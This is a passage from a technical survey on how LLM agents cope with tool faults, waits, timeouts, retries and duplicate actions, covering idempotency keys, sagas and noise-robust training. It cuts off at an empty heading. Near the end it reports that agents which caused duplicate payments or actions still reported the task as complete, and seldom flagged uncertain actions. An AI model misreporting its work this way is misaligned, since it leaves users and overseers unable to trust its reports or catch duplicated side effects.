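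| Wang, Hager and colleagues | One function unavailable for good | Find other functions | 36.5% to 44.9% of accuracy lost |
| Iannillo and colleagues | A permanent error on every call | Often none | 60% of the score lost |

The loss is larger when a workaround is harder to find. The tasks and models also differ, so the table doesn't prove that the faults alone cause this pattern.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

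Each method of choosing faults misrepresents real conditions differently. Wang, Chen and colleagues took their categories from records of real interactions but tuned the noise to cause harm, so it is probably worse than ordinary noise.

The MCP faults match the proportions of reported bugs, not how often calls fail in use. People are more likely to report a lasting bug than a server that was down for ten seconds, so Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix as a stress test. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults they injected were temporary or intermittent. Their main method of falsifying content replaced about a third of the words with random values, which may be easier to notice than a single wrong price. They also left out truncated results and some format changes.

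*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what tools returned when agents worked on nine public benchmarks. Of 177,700 results, 24,510 (13.8%) were errors, which the researchers sorted into eight families. Agents actually encountered these faults, though in benchmarks rather than everyday use. The collection also can't include silent faults, because they produce no error message.

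None of these methods measures how often real tools return plausible but false content, which would require checking a large sample of normal-looking results for accuracy. Many tests also simulate faults independently for each call, whereas real outages affect many calls in a row, so these tests overestimate how much an immediate retry helps.

### Training with faulty tools

If agents fail because the tools they trained with always worked, training them with faulty tools might help. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Act under Noise*, using a reinforcement-learning method called NoisyAgent.

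The model makes 64 attempts at each task. At first none of them contain noise. The program then adds user or tool noise to some attempts and compares success rates:

$$\Delta = \text{success rate without noise} - \text{success rate with noise}.$$

When $\Delta$ falls below 0.05, the model has adapted, and the program makes the noise harder and more frequent. At most half of the attempts contain noise. The method also compares each attempt only with others made under the same conditions. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its learning signal is

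$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the attempt's own group, either with or without noise, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within that group. Otherwise a good attempt with a broken tool could look bad beside an easy success with a working one.

The table compares NoisyAgent with GSPO, the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise. Each score is an average over six groups of tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench, and the noisy versions of the tasks come from AgentNoiseBench.

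| Model and training | No noise | Noise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 19.3% | 14.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPO | 28.6% | 22.1% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSPO | 35.9% | 27.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% | 85% |

Ordinary training and using a model four times as large each raised both scores but left the share almost unchanged. The result for the larger model fits the other evidence on model size. Training with noise raised the share by about nine percentage points.

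The amount of noise during training matters. On the food-delivery tasks, the 8B model scored 21.5% under noise after the full training and 16.0% after training without noise. When every training attempt contained noise, it scored 13.25%, and its score on clean tasks was also much lower than with ordinary training. This may be because a model that almost always fails has few successes to learn from.

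These results provide little evidence of how the model would handle kinds of fault it hasn't seen. Although the test tasks were new to the model, the kinds of tool noise in the test closely match the four used in training (failed, incomplete, misleading and redundant results).

The gains on clean tasks may also be limited to similar benchmarks. Dong and colleagues reproduced NoisyAgent because its trained model wasn't public, and tested it on other tool-use benchmarks. Their version scored lower than the original Qwen3-8B on BFCL v4 (35.6 vs. 40.4) and ACEBench (52.0 vs. 54.0), though an imperfect reproduction could account for some of the difference.

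### Learning from recoveries

NoisyAgent rewards success but doesn't show the model how to recover. Agent-Reflex adds examples of recovery, in three stages.

Dong and colleagues built 557 simulated environments based on real MCP services and injected faults from their eight families. Nine language models attempted the tasks. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 short recovery rules in total.

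The second stage turns these rules into training examples. The program rewinds a failed attempt to just before its first mistake, shows the model the relevant rule and lets it continue. In other examples, the model restarts the task with the rule, or a simulated user corrects the model. The program keeps only attempts that succeed. It leaves the user's corrections in the examples but deletes the rule, so the model has to learn the behavior without that hint.

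The third stage is reinforcement learning with a mixture of clean and noisy attempts. The model also rescores its own output with the recovery rule in view. For each token $a$ that follows a history $h$, the program calculates

$$\Delta = \log \pi(a \mid h, \text{rule}) - \log \pi(a \mid h),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the token. A positive value means that the rule makes this token more likely, and training then reinforces it. The model thus gets feedback on individual decisions as well as on whether the whole attempt succeeded.

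On five benchmarks without injected noise, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 58.6, compared with 40.2 before training and 53.6 for the best competing method of similar size. On AgentNoiseBench, it averaged 29.1, compared with 12.3 before training and 25.9 for NoisyAgent.

Much of Agent-Reflex's lead over NoisyAgent comes from better general performance. On τ²-bench, Agent-Reflex fell from 62.1 without noise to 45.9 with it, keeping 74% of its score. NoisyAgent fell from 42.8 to 37.6, keeping 88%. On VitaBench with noise, NoisyAgent scored 14.2 and Agent-Reflex 12.3. NoisyAgent's scores under noise match those Chen, Cai and colleagues published, so differences in test setup may affect the comparison.

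Dong and colleagues present the AgentNoiseBench results as evidence that their method generalizes to unseen perturbations. AgentNoiseBench is a better test of this than NoisyAgent's, because the training faults came from error messages, while the benchmark also includes misleading and redundant content. But the published scores combine all kinds of tool noise, so the model may have improved mainly on explicit errors like those it trained on. Training on some kinds of fault and testing only on others would show whether the method generalizes, particularly if the test included plausible but false results.

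## Deciding how long to wait

An agent that starts a slow operation has to find out when the operation finishes. The agent can block until then, check at intervals, sleep for the predicted duration, or keep working until a notification arrives. These strategies differ in how soon the agent learns the result and in how much they add to the model's context.

### Four ways to wait for a 40-second update

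In the web service example, the update finishes 40 seconds after the command returns. Wasted time in the table is the time from the end of the update until the agent learns that it has finished, excluding the model's response time. An agent that pauses before a check runs the pause and the check in one command.

| Strategy | What the agent does | Checks | Wasted time | Text added to the context |
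|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block until done | Runs `kubectl rollout status`, which returns when the update ends | 1 | None | One call and its result |
| Check at intervals | Asks for the status every 10 seconds | 4 | None here, but about 5 seconds on average | Four calls and their results |
| Predict and sleep | Sleeps for 60 seconds, then checks | 1 | 20 seconds | One call and its result |
| Be notified | Sets up a notification, then stops or does other work | 0 | The time the message takes to arrive | One call, its result and a message |

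Blocking looks best, but it works only if the harness lets the command run long enough, and mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit would be too short. Blocking also prevents the agent from doing anything else while it waits. If the agent checks at intervals, halving the interval halves the average delay but doubles the number of checks. Sleeping requires a good guess of how long the command will take, since an agent that slept for only 30 seconds would need to check again.

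Checking costs more than the added text suggests, because each check requires another model response, and the model has to reread the whole context to produce it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that this rereading made up as much as 73% of the cost of long sessions. With 100,000 tokens in the context, even a tiny call can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input. Four checks on the service could then cost as much as 40,000 new tokens, although they add only a few lines of text.

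### Waits of minutes and hours

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, give a simple model of these costs. Let $c$ be the cost of one model response, and $h$ the extra cost of carrying one earlier check in the context. Then $n$ checks cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c + ih) = nc + h\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of checks, so it makes up most of the total for long waits. Blocking takes one response, while a notification takes two, one to set it up and one to resume, however long the wait. The researchers therefore recommend blocking for calls of a few seconds and notification for waits that are long or of unknown length.

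The researchers checked the model in 400 simulated runs with jobs lasting from 10 minutes to 24 hours. An agent that checked every 15 minutes and kept its history used an average of 925 tokens on a one-hour job and 152,025 on a 24-hour job. An agent that saw only the current status at each check used 11,881 tokens on the 24-hour job. Using a plain script to watch the job and call the agent once took about 205 tokens at every duration. The researchers' notification system used about 920, because the agent also wrote itself a note and a second model decided whom to wake.

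Notifications can also fail. In another simulation by Hunt and colleagues, a model matched finished jobs to agents' written descriptions of what they were waiting for. It never woke the wrong agent, but it missed 9 of 250 matches. In those cases, an agent that relied only on the notification would wait forever, so an occasional check is useful.

### Who should keep track of time?

She and her colleagues argue that the agent should predict how long to wait, because it can interpret the command it has issued. Their example is `docker pull`, which downloads a software image. A program that averages past downloads would predict the same duration for a small base image and a huge one containing GPU software. A model can tell from the names which image is larger, or look up the size of an unfamiliar one.

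They also object that developers have to write and maintain waiting rules for each kind of operation. For example, in the service update, a harness that waited only for the command to exit would return 40 seconds too early. A model may have learned in training that the update continues after the command exits, even if the harness's developer never thought of it.

The case for having the harness do the waiting is that an ordinary program has a clock and can check every second with very little compute, without adding anything to the context. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes an update that made a harness for speeding up software wait up to 180 seconds for a command and return as soon as the command finished. Previously, the model had to respond again just to keep waiting. A 180-second wait would cover more than 96% of the calls in the TraceLab logs. Other systems handle longer waits. Microsoft Research's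 *Tell me when* describes a workflow that manages an agent's context and adjusts how often the agent checks, so that it can monitor something for days. Anthropic (2026) added a tool to Claude Code that watches a background process and delivers its events as messages.

None of these systems needs to predict durations accurately, which is a large advantage because durations depend on conditions the agent can't see. In *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an idle machine to repeat commands from recorded agent runs. The commands finished about ten times faster than in the original runs, and the ranking of the long commands by duration was unrelated to the original ranking. An agent may know which of two downloads is larger but not how busy the network is.

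Models are also poor at estimating how long their own work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that leading models' estimates were typically about four to six times too high. On pairs of tasks chosen so that the harder-looking one finished first, GPT-5 identified the longer task in only 2 of 11 cases. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three newer agents on forecasting their time for 222 tasks. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

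This evidence is weaker against She and colleagues than it first appears. Both studies covered whole tasks, including the model's own thinking, whereas an agent waiting for a download only has to judge how long a single external operation will take. Models also seem better at comparing durations than at estimating them in numbers. Garikaparthi found that they were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, and the newer agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. Models should therefore easily tell that a huge download will take longer than a small one.

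But a program can use the details of a command too. To manage a model server's memory, Tiwari and colleagues built a predictor that grouped past calls by their arguments. It worked better than one that used only the tool's name, and agent sessions finished up to 19% sooner. Such a predictor needs records of similar calls, so an agent's general knowledge is most useful for an operation nobody has logged.

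### Learning to predict a wait

In December 2025, She et al. tested how well models predict how long to wait, using three simulated Kubernetes operations. An image update took 35 seconds on average, a restart 45, and a cluster expansion 55. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Next 80B each played 12 rounds. In each round, an operation was already running, and the model could sleep for a chosen time or check whether the operation had finished. The prompt included a record of the model's earlier sleeps and checks.

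The researchers scored each round with

$$\text{Score} = N \cdot \exp\left(\frac{T_{\text{confirm}} - T_{\text{true}}}{T_{\text{true}}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of checks, $T_{\text{true}}$ is how long the operation took, and $T_{\text{confirm}}$ is when the agent confirmed that it was done. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 1. For a 40-second job, one check at second 60 scores $e^{20/40} \approx 1.65$. Checks every 10 seconds find the result without delay but score 4.

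This formula strongly favors long sleeps. Even a single check at second 95 would score slightly better than the four punctual ones. A second check doubles the score, which is as bad as finding out late by 69% of the job's duration. That is 28 seconds for a 40-second job, but almost seven hours for a ten-hour one. Few users would accept a seven-hour delay to save one check.

Gemini and Claude began with long sleeps and shortened them over the rounds, while GPT-5.1 was close from the start. Qwen slept for 60 seconds every time and still scored competitively. If each operation took exactly its average time, sleeping for 60 seconds would score 2.04, 1.40 and 1.10, or about 1.5 overall. The three durations are so similar that a model can score well without telling them apart. A wider range would have made this strategy's weakness clear, since a 60-second sleep would score about 60,000 on a five-second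 job, and a ten-minute job would require ten checks.

The prompt also included a strategy of starting with a cautious guess and then cutting the last successful wait by 10% to 20%. A model whose sleeps get shorter may therefore be following instructions rather than working out how to calibrate itself. She and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy came from experts.

A longer run with another model, Kimi K2, shows the limits of both its prior knowledge and its feedback. Its first guesses were 60 seconds for the expansion, 90 for the restart and 120 for the image update, the reverse of their true order. Caution partly explains these guesses, because the model deliberately chose longer waits than those already in its record. Over later rounds it cut its sleep for the restart from 90 seconds to 45. It then concluded that the system had become faster and chose 40, which is less than the restart's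 average duration. But a successful check after 45 seconds shows only that the restart took no longer than that, and the times in the record had fallen because the model chose shorter sleeps.

The experiment can't show who should keep track of time, because it compares models only with each other. Blocking until each operation finished would have scored a perfect 1 every time. A sleep command also keeps a synchronous agent from doing other work, just as a blocking command does.

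### Waiting for something that may never happen

Predicting a duration does not help if the event could come at any time. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, tested this kind of waiting with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including email, stock trading and music. In one task, the agent watches a list of new songs and likes one when its lyrics mention "subway". The event comes at a random moment within ten minutes. In 20 of the tasks, the event never comes, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. Agents that report success shortly before time runs out therefore fail these tasks.

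The researchers gave one version of their agent a tool that sleeps for a chosen number of seconds. The other version had a change-detection tool, which takes a description of the event and a maximum wait. This tool compares the page's text with the original every second. If the text has changed, the tool asks a language model whether the event has occurred, at first at most once every 10 seconds and later at most once a minute. These checks stay out of the agent's context.

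The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the only model tested on longer tasks. Reaction times cover only successful tasks in which the event occurred.

| Longest wait | Tool | Tasks completed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Sleep | 68 | $1.17 | 42.3 seconds |
| 10 minutes | Change detection | 75 | $0.23 | 51.7 seconds |
| 40 minutes | Sleep | 56 | $4.65 | 38.9 seconds |
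| 40 minutes | Change detection | 69 | $0.48 | 54.8 seconds |

On the 40-minute tasks, sleeping and checking cost 9.7 times as much at the median, and the agent completed 13 fewer tasks. The difference in cost is clear, but the difference in completed tasks is less certain, with a standard error of about 7 if the tasks are independent. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen 3.5 9B, tested only on the 10-minute tasks, completed about the same number with either tool, but sleeping cost about twice as much.

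Sleeping cost so much partly because the agents often chose to sleep for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. Longer sleeps would have cost less but delayed detection of the event, so the factor of 9.7 doesn't apply to every agent that sleeps.

On the longer tasks, most failures with the sleep tool came from agents giving up before the event. The same problem appeared on the 10-minute tasks in which nothing should happen. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 20 of these with the sleep tool and 19 with change detection. In one case, it ended the task by reporting that it had not found the mention it was supposed to wait for.

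Change detection did worse than the sleep tool when the agent had to open messages or pages to find what it needed. GPT-5.4 completed 50% of these tasks with change detection and 60% with the sleep tool. One likely reason is that change detection monitors only the page that is already open, while an agent that keeps waking up can look elsewhere.

### Dividing the work

With the change-detection tool, the model decides what to wait for and for how long, and a program watches for it. Claude Code similarly lets the model either schedule its own next check on a repeated task or hand the waiting to the monitoring tool. The model's estimate of the duration is still useful, because it can help the agent decide whether to start other work and when to suspect that something has gone wrong.

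Some tools report their progress, as `kubectl rollout status` does, so the running tool may provide better information than either side has. Liu and colleagues built a harness that reads these reports without changing what the agent sees. Halfway through a call, the harness's estimate of the remaining time was typically off by about a fifth of the call's duration, compared with a third for the best method based on past calls. When the call was 90% complete, the harness's error was under 10%, compared with about 80% for the other method.

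Some tools don't report their progress. In a test on coding tasks, the harness could measure the remaining work for only 20% of tool time, or 33% when it also had the model add progress messages to its own scripts. The researchers used the estimates to manage a model server's memory and did not pass them to the agents.

Some agents might make good use of time estimates. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told GPT-6 Astra how long to work, it typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, far less than the error in its own forecasts. Fable 5.1 missed by a factor of 2.9, so a model given a good estimate may still not act on it.

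## Timeouts, retries and actions carried out twice

An agent that stops waiting for a tool still has to decide what to do about the action it requested. It can repeat a call that only looks something up. But if the call pays an invoice, repeating it could pay the invoice twice, and moving on could leave it unpaid.

### What silence can mean

Suppose an agent calls a payment service and the request times out after 30 seconds. The request may have been lost before it reached the service, in which case no payment was made. The service may still be processing it and will make the payment later. Or the service may have made the payment, but its reply was lost. The caller can't tell these cases apart because it receives no reply in any of them.

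*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three ways to proceed without knowing the outcome of a request: send it again, assume that it succeeded, or try to undo it. The table applies them to the payment.

| What happened | Send it again | Assume success | Cancel and refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request lost | One payment | No payment | A refund for a payment that never happened |
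| Still running | Two payments | One payment, later | The refund may come too early, and the payment then stands |
| Reply lost | Two payments | One payment | The payment is reversed |

Each choice goes wrong in at least one case. Databases that share a transaction run a recovery protocol that eventually determines the transaction's outcome. An outside tool has no such protocol unless its developer provides one, so the outcome of a call can stay unknown indefinitely.

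*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested this situation in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and deployment. A ledger recorded every action that took effect. In matched pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out action had happened, the model took the same next step 87% of the time. Two runs of an identical case matched 82% of the time, so the models had no hidden clue to whether the action had happened.

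An explicit server error can be as ambiguous as a timeout, because the service may have completed the action before failing. The six strongest models almost never repeated a completed action after a timeout, but did so in 8% of runs after a misleading server error. Two weaker models did so in 47%.

### The odds of a double payment

Suppose 2% of payment calls go through after the caller has stopped waiting, and the harness blindly retries each one. If the calls are independent and the retries succeed, the chance of at least one double payment in a job with 50 payments is

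$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

The expected number of double payments is $50 \times 0.02 = 1$. As with slow calls, late payments would affect fewer jobs if they came in clusters, for example during an outage.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. Setting a web service to version 2 is idempotent, but announcing version 2 to the team isn't, because a repeat sends everyone a second message. Repeating an idempotent action can still do harm if something has changed since the first attempt. For example, if a colleague has returned the service to version 1, a late retry of the update command overrides that decision.

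### Idempotency keys

The standard protection for an action that isn't naturally idempotent is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. It works in four steps:

1. The caller creates a key for the payment before the first attempt and saves it.
2. The caller sends the key with the request.
3. The service pays, and stores the key together with the result.
4. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay again.

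The caller can then repeat the request with the same key until the service confirms that the action was carried out. Repeating the request ensures that the action happens at least once, and the shared key prevents it from happening more than once. This works whichever of the three cases caused the missing reply.

The method assumes that the service supports keys, keeps them for as long as a retry might arrive, and never records a payment without its key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that a draft protocol adds to the amount spent before it sends its reply. If the reply is lost and the retry has no stable key, the service can count the same cost twice. The proposed fix records the key, cost and result in a single step.

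In the simulated services, only billing and one social network originally accepted keys. Once every action that needed keys accepted them, agents used them in 98% of runs without special instruction. For requests that were still running at the timeout, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 61% to 9%. For requests that the network delivered twice, a fault that produces no error for the agent to notice, the share fell from 74% to 7%.

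### Reading the state before retrying

If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the caller can check whether the action happened before repeating it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that does this. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper pauses and reads the state. It reports success if the action took effect, retries once if the action clearly didn't, and doesn't resend if the result is unclear.

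The researchers tested the wrapper with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had been sent, and other faults delayed or truncated the results. With the wrapper, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

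In a separate test, most of the benefit came from checking. An agent that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for blind retries.

Checking works only if a finished action is visible and an absent one won't appear later. The second condition fails when the request is still running. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that no strategy based on checking alone can fix this. The agent must eventually resend a lost request to finish the task. Until then, a slow request looks exactly like a lost one, so the agent would resend that too. If the original takes effect after the retry, the action happens twice. The six strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of such runs.

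Waiting before checking whether a request took effect helps if the maximum delay is short and known. When requests always took effect 90 seconds late, the action was carried out exactly once in 43% of runs if the harness waited 60 seconds, and in 99% if it waited 120 seconds. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait reached only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Idempotency keys, which the harness attached automatically, reached 94% in 1.5 minutes.

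Agents produced fewer duplicates when they had no list of past actions to check (13%, compared with about 30% when they had one). Without the list, they usually asked a human operator, who in this simulation always knew the answer. When they had the list, they trusted it, although it didn't yet show the action.

### Growing and random pauses

Retries also need suitable timing. If a thousand clients lose contact with a service and all try again one second later, they may overload it just as it recovers. Engineers therefore increase the pause after each failure and make it partly random. One common rule draws the pause before retry $k$ at random from

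$$0 \ \text{ to } \ \min(M,\ b \cdot 2^{k-1}) \text{ seconds},$$

where $b$ is the first limit and $M$ is the maximum. With $b = 1$, the limits are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on up to $M$. The caller should also stop after a set number of attempts.

Retrying with growing pauses assumes that the fault is temporary. It protects the service from overload but can still repeat an action that has already been completed. When a program between the model and its tools automatically retried failed calls up to three times with growing pauses, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The program repeated completed actions before the model saw any error.

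### Compensating actions

A compensating action, such as a refund after a payment, undoes the practical effect of an earlier action. A saga is a sequence of actions in which each step has a compensating action. If a step fails, the harness runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

This requires a working compensating action for every step and a harness that can determine which steps happened. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed but together exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Other people may also have acted in the meantime. For example, withdrawing an offer doesn't undo the work a supplier started after receiving it.

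An alternative is to delay actions that can't be undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides actions into three kinds. Reversible actions, such as refundable reservations, run immediately and are followed by a compensating action if the task fails. Changes the harness can hold back, such as local file edits, take effect only once the task is ready to finish. Irreversible actions, such as emails, also wait until then.

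The researchers aborted 500 tasks that should never have sent an email. Using compensation alone, 400 emails were still sent, compared with 200 when restarting from a saved state. Atomix sent none, but it sent 300 in a test where the developer had classified email wrongly.

Atomix also completed 57% of customer-service tasks cleanly when 30% of calls had a fault, compared with 0% to 7% for most of the alternatives. Restarting from a saved state did about as well, at 53%, so Atomix's advantage over that method is its control of irreversible actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds outgoing actions in a queue and checks them before release. Neither approach can guarantee that a group of irreversible actions will either all happen or not happen at all. If a task requires two emails and the second fails after the first is sent, the harness can only report the problem.

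### Saved progress

Durable execution protects a long task against crashes. The harness saves the result of each step in permanent storage. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning, but reads the results of finished steps from storage instead of repeating those steps.

If the crash comes after a payment but before the harness saves the result, the restarted program makes the payment again, so each step still needs a key or some other protection. The method also assumes that the program will make the same request the second time, which is true of most ordinary programs but not of a language model.

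*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat an action. An agent using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B made a bank transfer with a unique reference that the model had written. The researchers then restored the agent to a point just before the transfer. The model wrote a new reference, so the bank treated the repeated request as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials, while ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The researchers also found reports of repeated or leftover actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

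The harness can prevent this error by saving the complete request, including its key, before sending it. After a crash, it resends the saved request instead of asking the model to write a new one.

### How a model can defeat a key

A model can also change the key when nothing has crashed. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, agents occasionally added "-retry1" to the original key, which made the service treat the retry as a separate action. Among retries of requests that were still running, 432 reused the original key and caused no duplicates, while two changed the key and both caused duplicates. The more common mistake was to send the first request without a key. This happened 56 times, and 68% of those retries caused a duplicate.

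Having the harness calculate the key doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period in which it occurs. If the model rewords an email before retrying, the key changes. With one-minute periods, a retry 40 seconds later also has a two-thirds chance of falling in the next period and getting a new key. Conversely, two intentional payments of the same amount to the same person in the same period would share a key, and the service would make only one.

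A safer method is to create a random key for each intended action and store it with the task. The system still has to determine whether a later request is a retry or a new action, which can be hard if the model changes the wording. *ACRFence* proposes using a second model to make this comparison but doesn't implement it.

### Idempotency without recovery

An idempotency key can prevent duplicates and still leave the agent unsure whether the action happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with a purpose-built harness. The agents' actions came from 96 recorded responses by two models, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to 24 invented cases. Xu reused these responses in every trial, so the study tests the harness and not the models' judgment. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a support ticket, and changing a case's status if its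 current status was the expected one.

There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. They covered ten kinds of fault:

- invalid authorization
- a crash after the harness had recorded the planned action
- a crash just before the action
- a lost or delayed reply
- a crash after the action but before the harness recorded it
- an error in saving evidence of the action
- an error in recording its completion
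- a pause or forced stop
- a repeated request
- tampering with the saved evidence

The full harness rejected unauthorized actions and kept a permanent list of planned and completed actions. It gave each action a stable key, which the target system checked to prevent repeats. After a fault, it checked the target system to see whether the action had happened, a step called reconciliation. It also saved evidence in a form that reveals tampering. Three simpler versions lacked the list, the protection against repeats and the reconciliation. Three others each lacked only one part of the full harness: the list, the reconciliation or the protection of the evidence.

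The table compares the versions most relevant to retries. The lost-reply results are from Linux. Windows gave the same counts, apart from one missing trial.

| Result | Each simpler version | Full harness without reconciliation | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action repeated after a crash or a repeated request | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Outcome unknown after a crash that followed the action | 34 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
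| Action repeated after a lost or delayed reply | 66 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Outcome unknown after a lost or delayed reply | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The study's title refers to the result in the middle column. Without reconciliation, the harness never repeated an action, but it also never determined whether the action had happened, so it couldn't finish the task.

This result depends partly on the harness's design. When the harness finds an unfinished action in its list, it reports the outcome as unknown and doesn't resend the request. If a service supports idempotency by returning the original result for a repeated key, resending the request with that key would reveal the outcome, but this helps recovery only if the harness or agent does it.

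Removing the permanent list caused no repeated actions in the 300 trials that tested for them, but it made recovery less reliable. In the 300 trials that tested recovery, which covered a partly different set of faults, the harness recovered in 200 without the list, while the full version recovered in all 300. Status changes also required the case to have the expected old status, which prevented some duplicates. After a lost reply, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update but none of the status changes, because the case's status had already changed.

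With these protections, the full harness handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also marked an action as complete only if evidence had been saved, so errors in saving the evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The trials reused a small set of cases on one machine at a time, with a target that Xu controlled, so the perfect scores show that the mechanisms worked as designed but don't predict failure rates in real use.

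### Choosing a remedy for each fault

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (June 2026) studied whether a harness should choose its response according to the type of fault. Their "self-healing" harness pauses and retries after a timeout, for example, but corrects the arguments after a format error and fetches new information if the old is out of date. It then checks the result, and it limits the number of recovery attempts.

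The main experiment had 100 simulated tasks and seven types of fault: timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed output, changed formats, partial responses, outdated information and contradictory evidence. The chance of a fault at each eligible tool step ranged from 0% to 50% in increments of ten percentage points. Each of the five methods had 1,800 runs.

| Method | All fault rates | 40% and 50% only | One recovery attempt |
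|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| New plan after each failure | 93.8% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| Fixed sequence, no recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | Not tested |

The last column comes from a separate test with fault rates of 20% and 40%. With five recovery attempts, all three methods in that test succeeded at least 99% of the time, so choosing the right remedy matters most when few attempts are available. Among runs with a timeout, self-healing succeeded in 79.3% and retries alone in 62.9%.

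These figures are weak evidence about payments, because the tools were lookups, calculators and similar functions that are safe to repeat, and the experiment didn't count duplicate actions. A harness could score 100% and still pay invoices twice. The main experiment also simulated the model's behavior. In a smaller test with a live model, all three recovery methods completed every task. Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter checks for tools with side effects, but leave those tools to future work.

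### What belongs in the tool, the harness and the model

The tool's developer has to provide the basic protection, because only the service can reliably reject a second copy of a request that is already on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* supports this. Differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when a check could reveal what had happened, but only 8% when it couldn't. In the latter case, the tool's features accounted for 81%. Tools should accept idempotency keys and offer a way to look up a request's status.

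Many tools don't advertise these features. The MCP standard lets a developer mark a tool as idempotent, but this is only a hint, and the protocol has no standard field for a key. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that 26% had no hints of any kind. Excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools, the figure was 47%. Some of these tools may still prevent duplicates internally, but an agent can't tell from the hints. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, one shopping protocol requires a key over its ordinary web interface but lets purchases made through MCP omit it.

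The harness should handle routine work that must be the same every time, such as creating and saving the key, reusing it for every attempt, controlling the pauses, and keeping a list of unresolved actions. It shouldn't automatically retry a payment that has no key. Three commercial and open-source harnesses produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, close to the 26% for a minimal harness, so ordinary harnesses evidently don't add this protection. When every tool accepted keys and the harness attached them, 99% of runs had exactly one effect per action.

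A harness's messages to the model can also lead to duplicate actions. One version of the harness included a notice that it would check before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12% when requests were still running, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model had relied on a check that couldn't detect unfinished requests.

That leaves the model with judgment calls, such as whether a second payment is intentional, whether the evidence is good enough, and when to ask a person. Instructions help with these. Without a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, weaker models' duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51% on faults that a check could resolve. Models are less dependable at reporting what they have done. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, and in 80% it listed no action as uncertain.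 The harness should therefore add unresolved actions to the final report rather than leave this to the model.

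## Interfaces and runtimes for calls that have not finished

When a tool call times out, the caller has no result and no way to refer to the original call when it asks again. A tool can avoid this by immediately returning an identifier, which the harness later uses to collect the result. This makes asynchronous function calling possible, in which an agent continues working while a call is pending. Asynchronous calling requires an interface that can describe unfinished calls and a runtime (the software that runs the model and its tools) that can act on those descriptions.

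### What the interface has to provide

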